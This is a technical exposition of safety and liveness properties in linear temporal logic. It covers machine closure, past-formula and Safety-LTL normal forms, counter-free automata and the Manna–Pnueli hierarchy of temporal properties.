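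| Trace | p W q | Fq | F(¬p ∨ q) | p U q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, {p}, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | true | true | true | true |
| {p}, {p}, {p}, … | true | false | false | false |
| {p}, ∅, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | false | true | true | false |
| {p}, ∅, ∅, … | false | false | true | false |

Fq and F(¬p ∨ q) differ only on the last trace, where p W q is false. Conjoining either formula with p W q gives p U q, so the liveness part is not unique.

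One property is weaker than another if it admits all the other's traces and more. Lamport notes that, with the safety part S fixed, the second part L can be replaced by any property between S ∧ L, the strongest choice, and ¬S ∨ L, the weakest. In the example, the strongest choice is p U q and the weakest is F(¬p ∨ q). The strongest choice need not be a liveness property, and p U q isn't one.

The theorem's liveness part is the weakest possible, whatever safety part we choose. Suppose P = S ∩ L, where S is any safety property. S contains P, so it also contains cl(P), which makes cl(P) the strongest possible safety part. Any trace of L that lies in cl(P) is then in both S and L, and hence in P. Every trace of L is therefore either in P or outside cl(P), so it belongs to the theorem's liveness part. Fq is still clearer to a person reading a specification, and using it instead leaves P unchanged.

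### Two liveness properties are enough

Alpern and Schneider also prove that if the alphabet has at least two letters, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties.

Let a and b be two different letters, Lₐ the set of traces that are eventually all a's, and L_b the set of traces that are eventually all b's. Both sets are dense, because we can append endless a's or endless b's to any finite word. P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b are also dense, since adding traces to a dense set leaves it dense. Their intersection is P, because no trace is in both Lₐ and L_b. The theorem fails with only one letter, because there is then only one trace and the only liveness property is the set containing it, so the empty property is not an intersection of liveness properties.

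The same idea works on G¬g, "the arbiter never grants anything", with FGg and FG¬g as the two disjoint liveness properties:

G¬g ≡ (G¬g ∨ FGg) ∧ FG¬g.

The first conjunct holds if there are no grants at all or if grants eventually become permanent. The second holds if grants eventually stop. Any finite run can be extended to satisfy each conjunct on its own, but once a grant occurs, no extension satisfies both. A specification made only of liveness properties can therefore forbid every grant.

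This fits poorly with reading "liveness" as "promises something good", since it isn't clear what good thing G¬g ∨ FGg promises. The definition requires only that no finite run rules the property out, so we can infer little from it about what the property contributes when combined with others.

### Machine closure

A conjunction of one safety and one liveness property can hide a prohibition in the same way. Consider

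G(a → G¬b) and Fb.

Here a means "the printer is off for good" and b means "a page comes out". The first formula, a safety property, requires that no page come out at or after a moment when a holds. The second, a liveness property, requires that a page come out at some point. If a holds at the first step, the run can still satisfy the safety formula by continuing without b, but no continuation satisfies both formulas. Together they forbid a before the first b, although neither does so alone.

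Abadi and Lamport introduced a name for pairs without this defect. They were studying specifications made of a state machine, which generates the allowed steps, and a supplementary property, which usually states the liveness requirements. Such a specification is machine closed if the supplementary property adds no safety requirement that the machine lacks. For a safety property S and a second property L, the condition is

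S = cl(S ∩ L).

Equivalently, every prefix of a trace in S extends to a trace in S ∩ L. The printer pair fails because {a} is a prefix of traces in S but not of any trace in S ∩ L. The closure of the conjunction is G(a → G¬b) ∧ (¬a W b). If we take this as the safety part and keep Fb, we get a machine-closed pair that describes the same set of traces. This repair always works, because the decomposition theorem uses cl(P) as its safety part. Machine closure therefore depends on how a specification is written, not just on the set of traces it describes.

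An algorithm can decide whether a specification of a finite-state system is machine closed, according to *Is there a decision procedure for telling whether a spec is machine-closed?* (Stephan, 2024). Stephan did not know of a tool that does this.

If (S, L) is machine closed, we can prove safety properties of S ∩ L without using liveness. Suppose every trace in S ∩ L satisfies some safety property Q. Since Q is closed and contains S ∩ L, it also contains cl(S ∩ L), which is S. So Q follows from S alone, and we can prove it from the initial states and the allowed steps. This fails in the printer example, where "no a before the first b" follows from the two formulas together but not from the safety formula alone.

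The other benefit is that a designer can see from the state machine which steps are legal. Lamport gives an example with a number x that starts at 1, where each step that changes x multiplies it by an integer from 2 to 7. The added liveness requirement is that x be odd infinitely often. Multiplying by an even number once makes x even forever, so the requirement implicitly forbids multiplying by 2, 4 or 6. A program that chooses steps using only the multiplication rule could make the requirement impossible to meet on its first step. A contributor to a 2020 mailing-list thread, *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, suggests a spatial version in which an agent on a grid must reach the top right corner and may move only up or to the right. An obstacle can create a dead end with no legal way out, and an agent that sees only its neighbouring squares can't tell that it is entering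 one.

In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport shows the same fault in a more realistic setting. Two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, and then uses the resource. If both raise their flags before either checks, they wait forever. A natural liveness requirement is that whenever a process can take a step, it eventually takes one. Adding this requirement rules out the deadlock in the specification, although the program can still deadlock. Suppose process 0 has raised its flag and process 1 has not. Process 0 can move, so the requirement implies that it eventually will. If process 1 now raised its flag, process 0 could never move again. The requirement therefore forbids process 1 to raise its flag at that moment, even though the code allows it.

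Weak fairness avoids this because it requires a process to take infinitely many steps only if, from some point on, it can always take one. In the deadlock neither process can move, so the deadlocked run satisfies weak fairness and stays in the specification, where a check for deadlock will find it. Strong fairness requires infinitely many steps whenever a step is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport cites a proof that weak and strong fairness conditions on a program's own actions always give a machine-closed specification, even when there are countably infinitely many conditions. He then gives a general definition of fairness, in which L is a fairness property for S if the pair is machine closed.

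F. Dederichs and R. Weber argued in 1990 that every specification should be machine closed. They blamed the Alpern–Schneider definitions for allowing a liveness property to rule out finite behaviour, which they called an anomaly. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues replied in *Preserving liveness* (1991) that the difficulty "lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition". They agreed that most reasonable specifications will be machine closed but refused to make it a rule. Lamport's specification of serialisability, a correctness condition for databases, is simple because it isn't machine closed. Even if designers avoided such specifications, ordinary steps in a proof that one specification implements another can produce them.

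The printer example supports Dederichs and Weber on that last point. Fb is a liveness property even under Sistla's absolute definition, the strictest that Alpern and Schneider considered, yet combining it with G(a → G¬b) still rules out any a before the first b. A narrower class of liveness properties would not help unless it excluded Fb itself. Dederichs and Weber instead proposed defining liveness relative to a given safety property, which amounts to requiring the pair to be machine closed.

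## Thomas's characterisation of safety in temporal logic

Safety depends only on the set of traces, unlike machine closure, which depends on how a designer writes the specification. Two equivalent formulas therefore either both define a safety property or both don't. But designers work with formulas, and the definition of safety is awkward to apply to a formula because it quantifies over all traces and all their continuations. Thomas (1988), in *Safety- and liveness-properties in propositional temporal logic*, studied how safety and liveness properties appear in LTL. For safety, the problem is to find a kind of formula that always defines a safety property and can express every safety property expressible in LTL.

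### The normal form

The solution uses past formulas. Cimatti and colleagues credit it to Thomas and to a 1992 paper by Chang, Manna and Pnueli. For a property P that LTL can express:

- P is a safety property if and only if some formula Gα defines it, where α is a past formula.
- P is a co-safety property if and only if some formula Fα defines it, where α is a past formula.

The easy direction is that Gα defines a safety property whenever α is a past formula. Whether α holds at position i depends only on the letters up to and including position i. If Gα is false on a trace, then α is false at some position i, and it is also false there on every other trace that begins with the same i + 1 letters, so those letters are a bad prefix. Similarly, if Fα is true on a trace because α holds at position i, then Fα is true on every trace that begins with the same i + 1 letters.

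The restriction on α is essential. G(r → Fg) also begins with G, but it is a liveness property because Fg refers to later positions. A formula that begins with F is not necessarily a liveness property. For example, ¬Y⊤ is true only at position 0, so F(r ∧ ¬Y⊤) requires only a request in the first letter, which is both a safety and a co-safety property.

A safety formula need not already have the form Gα. "A grant within ten steps of every request" looked ahead from the request when we wrote it with X's. To put it in the normal form, we look back from the deadline:

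G(Y¹⁰r → (g ∨ Yg ∨ YYg ∨ … ∨ Y¹⁰g)).

If a request occurred exactly ten steps ago, a grant must have occurred then or since. At positions 0 to 9, Y¹⁰r is false, so the formula imposes no constraint.

Past formulas define exactly the star-free languages of finite words, so we can also state the theorem in terms of languages. Let K be the language that ¬α defines. A trace satisfies Gα exactly when none of its nonempty prefixes is in K, so the safety properties of LTL are those that a star-free set of forbidden prefixes can define. Cimatti and colleagues write the co-safety properties as KΣ^ω, meaning a word from a star-free language K followed by any infinite word.

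A formula about the future can also describe the words in K, if we evaluate it on the finite word alone. Replacing every S in a past formula by U and every Y by X gives a future formula that is true at the first letter of the reversed word exactly when the past formula is true at the last letter of the original. Reversing every word of a star-free language gives another star-free language, so there is a future formula β that is true at the first letter of a finite word exactly when the word is in K.

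We therefore need to know which word a formula applies to. On finite words, G(r → Fg) is equivalent to ¬*pending* at the last letter. If we require it of every nonempty prefix of a trace, we get G¬*pending*, which is equivalent to G(r → g) and requires an immediate grant for every request. If we require it of at least one nonempty prefix, we get F¬*pending*, which means that at some moment no request is outstanding. We get the usual liveness property only when we evaluate the formula on the infinite trace itself.

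### The first-order version

Thomas also characterised these properties in first-order logic, and Cimatti and colleagues restate his result. A formula φ(x) with one free variable x is bounded if each of its quantifiers has the form ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ …) or ∀y (y ≤ x → …), so it refers only to x and earlier positions. An LTL property is a safety property exactly when some sentence ∀x φ(x) with bounded φ defines it, and a co-safety property exactly when some sentence ∃x φ(x) with bounded φ defines it.

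For example, the requirement that every grant answers a waiting request, which we wrote as G(g → (r ∨ Y *pending*)), becomes

∀x (g(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ r(y) ∧ ∀z (z ≤ x → ¬(y ≤ z ∧ z < x ∧ g(z))))).

A grant at x requires a request at some position y ≤ x, with no grant from y to x − 1. Since y is bounded by x, only x ranges over the whole trace. By contrast, the direct translation of G(r → Fg) is ∀x (r(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x ∧ g(y))), where y can be arbitrarily far after x. No rewriting can bound y by x, because the property isn't a safety property.

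The first-order version follows from the temporal one. A bounded φ(x) is a first-order statement about the finite word that ends at x. On finite words, first-order logic and past formulas define the same languages, so we can replace φ(x) with a past formula α evaluated at x. The quantifier ∀x then corresponds to G, and ∃x to F.

Cimatti and colleagues propose another first-order fragment, Safety-FO, in which a universal quantifier may range over all later positions, but an existential one may range only between two positions already chosen. Translating in either direction between Safety-FO formulas with one free variable and Thomas's universal sentences increases their length at most linearly. We therefore don't need the full power of first-order logic that Thomas's version allows on the prefix.

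### From a safety property to a past formula

The remaining step is to find a suitable α for every safety property in LTL. This α should be true on exactly the finite words that have at least one continuation in the property. One proof that such a formula exists uses automata.

1. **Build a deterministic automaton.** Let P be the property, and for each finite word u let C(u) be the set of traces β such that uβ is in P. The automaton has one state for each different set C(u). It starts in C(ε), where ε is the empty word, and on a letter a it moves from C(u) to C(ua). This is well defined because β is in C(ua) exactly when aβ is in C(u). There are finitely many states. Some Büchi automaton recognises P, and C(u) depends only on which of its states a run can reach by reading u. If the Büchi automaton has n states, there are at most 2ⁿ different sets C(u).

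2. **Show that it has no counter.** Suppose a word x takes the automaton around a cycle of two or more distinct states, beginning at C(u). Because P is in LTL, there is a number m such that replacing m successive copies of x by m + 1 copies never changes whether a trace is in P. So uxᵐβ and uxᵐ⁺¹β are either both in P or both outside it, for every β, and therefore C(uxᵐ) = C(uxᵐ⁺¹). But these are neighbouring states on the cycle, which we assumed to be different.

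3. **Mark the states from which some trace is accepted.** These are the states C(u) that are not empty. Now treat the automaton as one for finite words that accepts in the marked states. It accepts u exactly when u has a continuation in P. The transitions have not changed, so there is still no counter.

4. **Take a past formula for the accepted words.** A regular language of finite words is definable in LTL if its smallest deterministic automaton has no counter. Ours may not be the smallest, but merging states cannot create a counter. Without counters, reading x over and over always leads to a state that x no longer changes, and this remains true after merging. So LTL defines the accepted words, and a past formula α does too. At the last letter of a nonempty word, α is true exactly when the word has a continuation in P.

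5. **Put G in front.** A trace satisfies Gα exactly when every nonempty prefix of it has a continuation in P, which means that the trace is in cl(P). P is a safety property, so cl(P) = P and Gα defines P.

The co-safety half follows by taking complements. If P is a co-safety property in LTL, its complement is a safety property in LTL, so some Gα defines the complement, where α is a past formula. Then F¬α defines P, and ¬α is also a past formula.

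The bound of 2ⁿ in step 1 comes from the subset construction. This construction fails for Büchi automata in general, but it works here because we only need to know whether a word has some continuation in P, which depends only on the set of states the word can reach. Geatti and Montanari count this among the practical benefits of the safety fragment, since a program can use the subset construction instead of Safra's much more complicated one.

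For a safety property, the marked automaton also works directly on infinite traces. It has at most one unmarked state, which corresponds to the empty set and which no run can leave. A trace is in the property exactly when its run never enters this state. Cimatti and colleagues describe two published versions of this idea. Manna and Pnueli divide the states of a deterministic automaton into a good and a bad region, with no transition from bad to good. Černá and Pelánek use an acceptance condition that depends on which states a run visits at all, rather than which it visits infinitely often. Both versions characterise the safety properties of LTL if the automata must also be counter-free.

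### Two formulas worked through

Until is a good first test because it shows what the construction does with a property that is not a safety property. The automaton for p U q has three states. In *open*, the remaining trace must satisfy p U q. In *settled*, the formula holds however the trace continues, and in *failed*, it can no longer hold.

| From | on {p} | on {q} or {p, q} | on ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
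| *open* (initial) | *open* | *settled* | *failed* |
| *settled* | *settled* | *settled* | *settled* |
| *failed* | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* |

We mark *open* and *settled*. A finite word avoids *failed* exactly when p holds at each of its positions before the first q, or at all of them if there is no q. The past formula H(p ∨ Oq) expresses this. Putting G in front gives GH(p ∨ Oq), which simplifies to G(p ∨ Oq).

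This formula is equivalent to p W q. If q never holds, both formulas require p to hold forever. If q first holds at position j, then Oq is false before j and true from j on, so both require p at exactly the positions before j. The table for p W q is the same as the one for p U q, except that *open* stands for the traces that satisfy p W q, so the construction gives the same result for both. For p W q, this result is the original property in normal form, and for p U q it is the closure.

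Dropping the H changed α without changing the property. The word {p}, ∅, {q} has no continuation that satisfies p W q, yet p ∨ Oq is true at its last letter. G(p ∨ Oq) is still false on every continuation, because p ∨ Oq is false at the second letter. Other choices of α can become false later than necessary. G¬r and G¬Yr both define the property "there are never any requests", but after the single letter {r} the formula ¬Yr is still true, although any next letter will make it false. The α from step 4 is false as soon as a violation is inevitable, so it is the better choice for a program that checks α at every step.

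The second formula, G(r → XXg), requires a grant exactly two steps after each request. Its automaton has five states. Four record whether a grant is due at the next position and whether one is due at the position after that, and the fifth is for failure. Looking back from the moment when the grant is due gives the normal form

G(YYr → g).

Yφ is false at position 0 by the table in the opening section, so YYr is false at positions 0 and 1, and the formula requires no grant there. Cimatti and colleagues also define a weak version of yesterday, which is true at position 0 whatever φ is. If we used it here, the formula would require grants at positions 0 and 1 even without any requests, and the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … would violate it.

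This automaton can switch between states forever without having a counter. Suppose requests arrive at every other position and there is a grant at every position. The state then alternates, but only because the letters do. If x is the word formed by the two alternating letters, and the automaton reads x repeatedly, it soon ends each reading in the same state. A counter would require a word whose repetitions keep moving the automaton among different states.

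### A safety property that LTL cannot express

The property "p holds at every even position" is a safety property, since any violation happens at a definite position. Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that LTL can't express it, and counter-freeness explains why. The automaton from step 1 has three states: *even* (the next position is even), *odd* (the next position is odd) and failure. The letter {p} moves it from *even* to *odd* and back, so the automaton has a counter.

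The same idea gives a direct proof, using a trace with m copies of {p}, then one ∅, then {p} forever. Position m is the only one where p fails, so the trace has the property exactly when m is odd. If an LTL formula defined the property, then for large enough m, adding another copy of {p} could not change whether the trace satisfies the formula. But each extra copy changes the parity of m, and therefore whether the trace has the property.

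So the gap in expressive power between Büchi automata and temporal logic, which Alpern and Schneider (1987) mention in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, exists even among safety properties. Without step 2, the proof still shows that every regular safety property consists of the traces whose prefixes all belong to some regular language. Requiring that language to be star-free gives the safety properties of LTL.

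In practice a designer can close this gap by adding a proposition e to the system that records whether the position is even. Then

e ∧ G(e ↔ X¬e) ∧ G(e → p)

expresses the requirement, because the first two conjuncts make e true at exactly the even positions. The system now does the counting, and the formula only has to refer to e.

### Closures stay in LTL

The proof uses the assumption that P is a safety property only at the end, to replace cl(P) by P. The first four steps work for any property P in LTL and show that Gα defines cl(P), so the closure of every LTL property is also in LTL.

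The closure of every LTL property can itself be expressed in LTL. This does not follow from the normal-form theorem alone, because that theorem covers only safety properties that LTL can express, and the closure of some LTL property might have needed a more powerful notation. Petric Maretic, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2014) present the result separately in *LTL is closed under topological closure*.

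We can now write out both parts of the decomposition theorem in LTL. If φ is an LTL formula and α is the past formula from step 4, then

φ ≡ Gα ∧ (φ ∨ F¬α).

The first conjunct defines the closure. The second is the theorem's liveness part, since F¬α is true on exactly the traces outside the closure. For p U q we can take α to be p ∨ Oq. The second conjunct is then (p U q) ∨ F(¬p ∧ H¬q), which is true if p U q holds or if p is false at some position and q has not held at or before that position. The general method for repairing a specification that is not machine closed also stays in LTL, because it replaces the safety part with the closure of the whole specification, which is definable in LTL.

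Applying the construction to ¬φ also gives a past formula, which is true as long as some continuation violates φ. Once it becomes false, φ is guaranteed. Every LTL formula φ therefore has two past formulas, one that becomes false when φ can no longer be satisfied and another that becomes false when φ can no longer be violated.

The normal form also fits the topological view, in which formulas of the form Gα define the closed sets of traces in LTL and those of the form Fα define the open ones. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna extends these two classes to a larger classification and describes each class in terms of languages, topology, formulas and automata.

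### Semigroups, liveness and decidability

Thomas's paper is subtitled "characterizations and decidability", and the European Digital Mathematics Library lists "semigroup" among the paper's keywords. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation. Every finite deterministic automaton has a semigroup of functions on its states. Each nonempty word x defines a function that takes each state to the one the automaton reaches from it by reading x, and reading one word after another composes their functions. There are finitely many such functions because there are finitely many states. The functions of a language's smallest automaton form the language's syntactic semigroup.

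Cohen and colleagues explain how to tell from this semigroup whether temporal logic can define a language of finite words. The definable languages are the star-free ones, and Schützenberger proved that a regular language is star-free if and only if its syntactic semigroup is group-free, meaning that it contains no group with more than one element. A finite semigroup is group-free exactly when the powers s, s², s³, … of every element s eventually become constant.

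The semigroup of the automaton for p U q has three elements. The letter {p} leaves every state unchanged, both letters that contain q move *open* to *settled*, and ∅ moves *open* to *failed*. Composing any two of these functions gives one of the same three. Applying any of them twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the semigroup is group-free.

For "p at every even position", the letter {p} swaps the states *even* and *odd*. Applying this swap twice gives the identity, so its powers alternate between the swap and the identity. These two functions form a group with two elements, so by Schützenberger's theorem no LTL formula defines the prefixes of this property.

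A regular safety property can be expressed in LTL exactly when its set of prefixes is star-free. The first four steps of the proof show that every safety property in LTL has a star-free set of prefixes. Conversely, if the set of prefixes is star-free, some past formula α defines it, and Gα defines the property. This condition is decidable, because an algorithm can compute the semigroup and check the powers of each element, working only with finite words.

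An LTL property is also a liveness property exactly when all the states of its automaton are marked, because every finite word then has a continuation in the property. The automaton for G(r → Fg) has two states, one where a request is waiting and one where none is. A later grant is possible from either state, so both are marked. We can therefore take α to be ⊤, and the closure G⊤ contains every trace.

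This does not give liveness a normal form as convenient as Gα is for safety. Every formula φ ∨ F¬α defines a liveness property if α is true on exactly the prefixes of traces that satisfy φ, and every LTL liveness property has such a formula, with α = ⊤. But we cannot tell from the shape of the formula whether α meets this condition. For instance, if φ is G¬g and α is ⊤, the formula has the right shape but is equivalent to G¬g, which is not a liveness property. For safety, by contrast, α can be any past formula, so we only need to look at a formula's operators to check that it has the form Gα.

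An algorithm can still decide both questions for an arbitrary LTL formula φ by constructing α and testing two formulas for validity. Every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies Gα, so φ defines a safety property exactly when Gα → φ is valid. It defines a liveness property exactly when Gα is valid. For p U q, with p ∨ Oq as α, both tests fail. The trace {p}, {p}, {p}, … satisfies G(p ∨ Oq) but not p U q, and the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … does not satisfy G(p ∨ Oq). The past formula α can be very long, so practical procedures use automata instead of writing it out.

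## Safety formulas without past operators, and the classes beyond safety

To use the normal form Gα, a designer has to look back from the moment of a possible violation, but people usually write requirements about what should happen next. A second normal form for safety uses only future operators.

### Safety-LTL

Safety-LTL consists of the LTL formulas in which negation applies only to atomic propositions and the only temporal operators are X, G, R and W. Negation is restricted because ¬G¬g is equivalent to Fg, which is not a safety property. Cimatti and colleagues keep only next (X) and release (R) as basic operators, because Gφ is ⊥ R φ and φ W ψ is ψ R (φ ∨ ψ). (The abstract of their paper lists "until" instead of "release", but the definition uses release.)

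"A grant within ten steps of every request" is already in this form, since r → φ abbreviates ¬r ∨ φ. The rule that every grant must answer a waiting request used the past operator S when we first wrote it. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, expresses the same rule without past operators:

(¬g W r) ∧ G(g → X(¬g W r)).

There is no grant before the first request, and after each grant there is no other until a new request arrives.

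Sistla proves by induction that all such formulas express safety properties. The argument is short in terms of bad prefixes:

- **Atoms.** The first letter settles p and ¬p.
- **∧ and ∨.** Intersections and finite unions of safety properties are safety properties.
- **Next.** If a trace violates Xφ, the trace without its first letter has a bad prefix for φ. Putting the first letter back gives a bad prefix for Xφ.
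- **Weak until.** If a trace violates φ W ψ, then φ fails at some first position j, and ψ fails at every position from 0 to j. Each of these j + 2 failures shows after finitely many letters, so some prefix of the trace is long enough to show them all. No continuation of that prefix satisfies φ W ψ.
- **Always and release.** Gφ is φ W ⊥, and φ R ψ is ψ W (φ ∧ ψ).

The weak-until step would not work for U. A trace can violate φ U ψ simply because ψ never holds, and no finite prefix is enough to establish that ψ never holds.

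A formula outside Safety-LTL can still express a safety property. For example, p ∧ (Fq ∨ G¬q) contains F, but the part in brackets is valid, so the formula is equivalent to p. A more natural example is (p U q) ∨ Gp, which is p W q written with U and G. Sistla suggests also admitting any formula provably equivalent to one of the permitted form. This admits both examples, but one can then no longer recognise a safety formula from its operators alone.

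Safety formulas with fewer temporal operators express narrower classes of safety properties. Sistla shows that without X, repeating a letter of a satisfying trace never causes a violation. If G is the only temporal operator, deleting letters after the first doesn't cause one either. One such formula is G(p ∨ G¬p), "once p fails, it never returns". An observer who sees the start of a run and misses some later moments will never falsely report a violation of these formulas, but could do so for ¬g W r after missing the request.

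For formulas with only G, Sistla also proves the converse. If a Büchi automaton recognises a safety property that survives both repetition and deletion, some formula with only G defines it. The proof divides the automaton's states into groups whose members can all reach each other. By going round a group and deleting unwanted letters, we can get the group's letters in any order. The order within a group therefore doesn't matter, and a formula of the form

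G(γ₀ ∨ G(γ₁ ∨ … ∨ Gγₘ)),

together with a condition on the first letter, describes a passage through m + 1 groups, where γⱼ allows the letters of group j.

### Every safety property in LTL has such a formula

Sistla believed that X and W were enough to express every safety property in LTL, but he only sketched a proof, which he called complex. Cimatti and colleagues credit the theorem to Chang, Manna and Pnueli in 1992. They add that the 1992 proof is also a sketch and depends on two difficult translations from other publications. According to them, some authors still presented the question as open in 2021.

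Their own proof is self-contained. It deals with co-safety properties, for which the permitted operators are X, U and F, and then takes complements.

1. **Describe the good prefixes.** A co-safety property in LTL consists of the traces that have a prefix in some star-free language K. A first-order sentence defines K on finite words.
2. **Move to infinite traces.** The property becomes "there is a position y such that the part of the trace up to y satisfies the sentence". The quantifiers of the original sentence now range only over this part. The result belongs to coSafety-FO, the dual of Safety-FO, in which the two kinds of quantifier swap roles.
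3. **Put the positions in order.** Every coSafety-FO formula with one free variable is equivalent to a disjunction of statements of a single kind. Each says that there are positions x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, starting at the current one, such that the letter at xⱼ satisfies αⱼ and every letter strictly between xⱼ₋₁ and xⱼ satisfies βⱼ. This step adapts Rabinovich's proof of Kamp's theorem.
4. **Translate into LTL.** For n = 2, such a statement becomes α₀ ∧ X(β₁ U (α₁ ∧ X(β₂ U α₂))), and longer lists continue in the same way.

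Negating the result and pushing the negation inwards turns each U into an R, which gives a Safety-LTL formula for the complement.

The theorem depends on traces being infinite. On a finite word, X⊤ is false at the last letter and true everywhere else, so φ R (φ ∨ X⊤) is equivalent to Fφ. Cimatti and colleagues show that on finite words Safety-LTL can therefore express everything LTL can. To get exactly the safety properties of finite words, we have to replace X with a weak version that is always true at the last letter.

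### What the translations cost

The translation from Safety-LTL to Safety-FO increases the length of a formula at most linearly. The reverse translation can produce extremely long formulas because step 3 combines two ordered lists of positions by writing a separate disjunct for each way of interleaving them, and nested formulas repeat this growth. Cimatti and colleagues report that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the length of the result.

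They leave open whether a better translation could keep the length polynomial. A theorem Larry Stockmeyer proved in the 1970s appears to rule this out. He showed that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide whether some finite word satisfies a given first-order sentence. Step 2 turns such a sentence into a coSafety-FO formula of similar length, if we add a letter to mark the end of the word. If this formula had an LTL equivalent of polynomial length, the shortest word satisfying the sentence would be at most exponentially long. We could then decide whether such a word exists by trying every word up to that length, which is faster than Stockmeyer's theorem allows.

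Avoiding past operators can also make a formula exponentially longer. An example is the property that every position agreeing with position 0 on p₁, …, pₙ also agrees with it on p₀. Let *first* stand for ¬Y⊤, which is true only at position 0. Then O(*first* ∧ p) is true exactly when p is true at position 0, so we can express the property as a formula Gα whose length is proportional to n.

Suppose a formula ψ of length m defines the same property with future operators only. Then Gψ requires ψ to hold at every position as if that position were the start, so any two positions that agree on p₁, …, pₙ must also agree on p₀. A Büchi automaton for Gψ must store which value of p₀ goes with each of the 2ⁿ combinations of the other propositions, so it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. But a formula of length m has a Büchi automaton with only 2^O(m) states, so m must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, and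 this bound also holds for any Safety-LTL formula for the property.

In the other direction, the construction of α in the previous section starts from a Büchi automaton whose size may be exponential in the length of the formula, and then makes it deterministic. The deterministic automaton, from which we then write α, can have doubly exponentially many states. This is a limit of the construction only, and a particular formula may have a much shorter α.

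### The hierarchy

Safety and co-safety (here called guarantee) are the two lowest classes in Manna and Pnueli's 1990 classification. In the table, α and β stand for past formulas. A G_δ set is an intersection of countably many open sets, and an F_σ set is a union of countably many closed sets.

| Class | Form | Topology | A version of "requests get grants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Gα | closed | a grant within ten steps of every request |
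| Guarantee | Fα | open | r → Fg |
| Obligation | conjunctions of formulas Gα ∨ Fβ | both G_δ and F_σ | Fr → F(g ∧ Or) |
| Recurrence | GFα | G_δ | G(r → Fg) |
| Persistence | FGα | F_σ | G(r → FGg) |
| Reactivity | conjunctions of formulas GFα ∨ FGβ | finite Boolean combinations of G_δ sets | GFr → GFg |

The promise in the last column differs by class. The guarantee version covers only a request at position 0. The obligation version requires a grant at or after the first request, but none for later requests. The recurrence version covers every request, and the persistence version requires grants to become permanent after any request. The reactivity version lets the arbiter ignore all requests if there are only finitely many, but requires infinitely many grants if there are infinitely many requests.

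G(r → Fg) can be written in the form GFα. It is equivalent to GF¬*pending*, "infinitely often, no request is outstanding", because an unanswered request would make *pending* true from then on. In topological terms, GFg is the intersection over all k of the open sets "at least k grants", and FGp is the union over all k of the closed sets "p holds from position k on".

The classes overlap, unlike safety and liveness, which have only Σ^ω in common. Every safety property is also both a recurrence and a persistence property, because Gα is equivalent to both GFHα and FGHα. The same is true of every guarantee property, because Fα is equivalent to both GFOα and FGOα. The obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. The reactivity class contains all the others, and Manna and Pnueli state that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula.

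Safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence are each closed under finite unions and intersections, so a conjunction of formulas from one of these classes stays in that class. But in the obligation and reactivity classes, conjunctions of n + 1 basic formulas can express properties that conjunctions of n cannot.

Manna and Pnueli show that a property finite automata can recognise has a deterministic Büchi automaton exactly when it is a recurrence property. "Only finitely many a's" is a persistence property but not a recurrence property, which is why the attempt to build such an automaton for it failed.

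Weak fairness for a step is the recurrence property "infinitely often, the step is impossible or the system takes it". Strong fairness is a reactivity property of the same form as GFr → GFg.

Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, also defines a syntactic class of formulas for each level. As with Safety-LTL, every LTL property at a given level has a formula in the matching syntactic class. An example in Spot's documentation sorts 200 random formulas over two propositions by the lowest level each belongs to. Of these, 44 are safety only, 46 are guarantee only and 59 are both. Another 11 are obligation formulas, 15 are recurrence and 19 are persistence. Only the remaining 6 require reactivity, the most general level, though random formulas are a poor guide to real specifications.

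### Liveness across the hierarchy

Every level above safety contains both liveness properties and properties that are not liveness properties, so liveness is not itself one of the levels. For example, Fg and p U q are both guarantee properties, but only Fg is a liveness property. Similarly, GFg and p ∧ GFg are both recurrence properties, but p ∧ GFg is not a liveness property because it restricts the first letter and so has bad prefixes.

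The levels measure how complicated the condition on prefixes is. Adding traces to a liveness property always gives another liveness property, however complicated the added set is, whereas adding traces to a property in any of the levels can take it out of that level.

Manna and Pnueli show that any property P in a level other than safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property from the same level as P. In the decomposition theorem, the liveness part is the union of P and the complement of cl(P). This complement is open, so it is a guarantee property, and the union of a guarantee property with a property from any level other than safety stays in that level. For example, the liveness part of a recurrence property is also a recurrence property, so it never requires full reactivity.

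Some narrower kinds of liveness have a simple test. Sistla proves that a formula φ expresses absolute liveness exactly when φ is satisfiable and equivalent to Fφ. He calls a property a fairness property if adding or deleting a finite prefix never changes whether a trace satisfies it. A formula φ expresses a fairness property exactly when φ is satisfiable and φ, Fφ and Gφ are all equivalent. One example is GFr → GFg.

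For liveness in general, Manna and Pnueli give the form

F((α₁ ∧ Xψ₁) ∨ … ∨ (αₙ ∧ Xψₙ)),

where the αᵢ are past formulas and the ψᵢ are satisfiable future formulas. At every position of every trace, at least one αᵢ must be true. Such a formula always expresses liveness. Given any finite word, some αᵢ is true at its last letter, and we can continue the word with a trace that satisfies ψᵢ.

They state without proof that every liveness property in LTL has a formula of this form. We can prove it with the deterministic automaton from the previous section, whose states are the sets C(u) of traces that complete a word u to a trace in P.

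- Because the automaton has no counter, each state has a past formula αᵢ that is true at the last letter of exactly the nonempty words that lead there.
- Each state also has a future formula ψᵢ that defines its set C(u). To find it, we start with a future formula for P and read u letter by letter, replacing the parts about the present with their truth values and keeping what remains for the next step.
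- P is a liveness property, so every C(u) is nonempty and every ψᵢ is satisfiable.

Wherever we split a trace into u and β, it is in P exactly when β is in C(u), so the formula above is true on exactly the traces in P. For G(r → Fg), the result is

F((*pending* ∧ X(Fg ∧ G(r → Fg))) ∨ (¬*pending* ∧ XG(r → Fg))).

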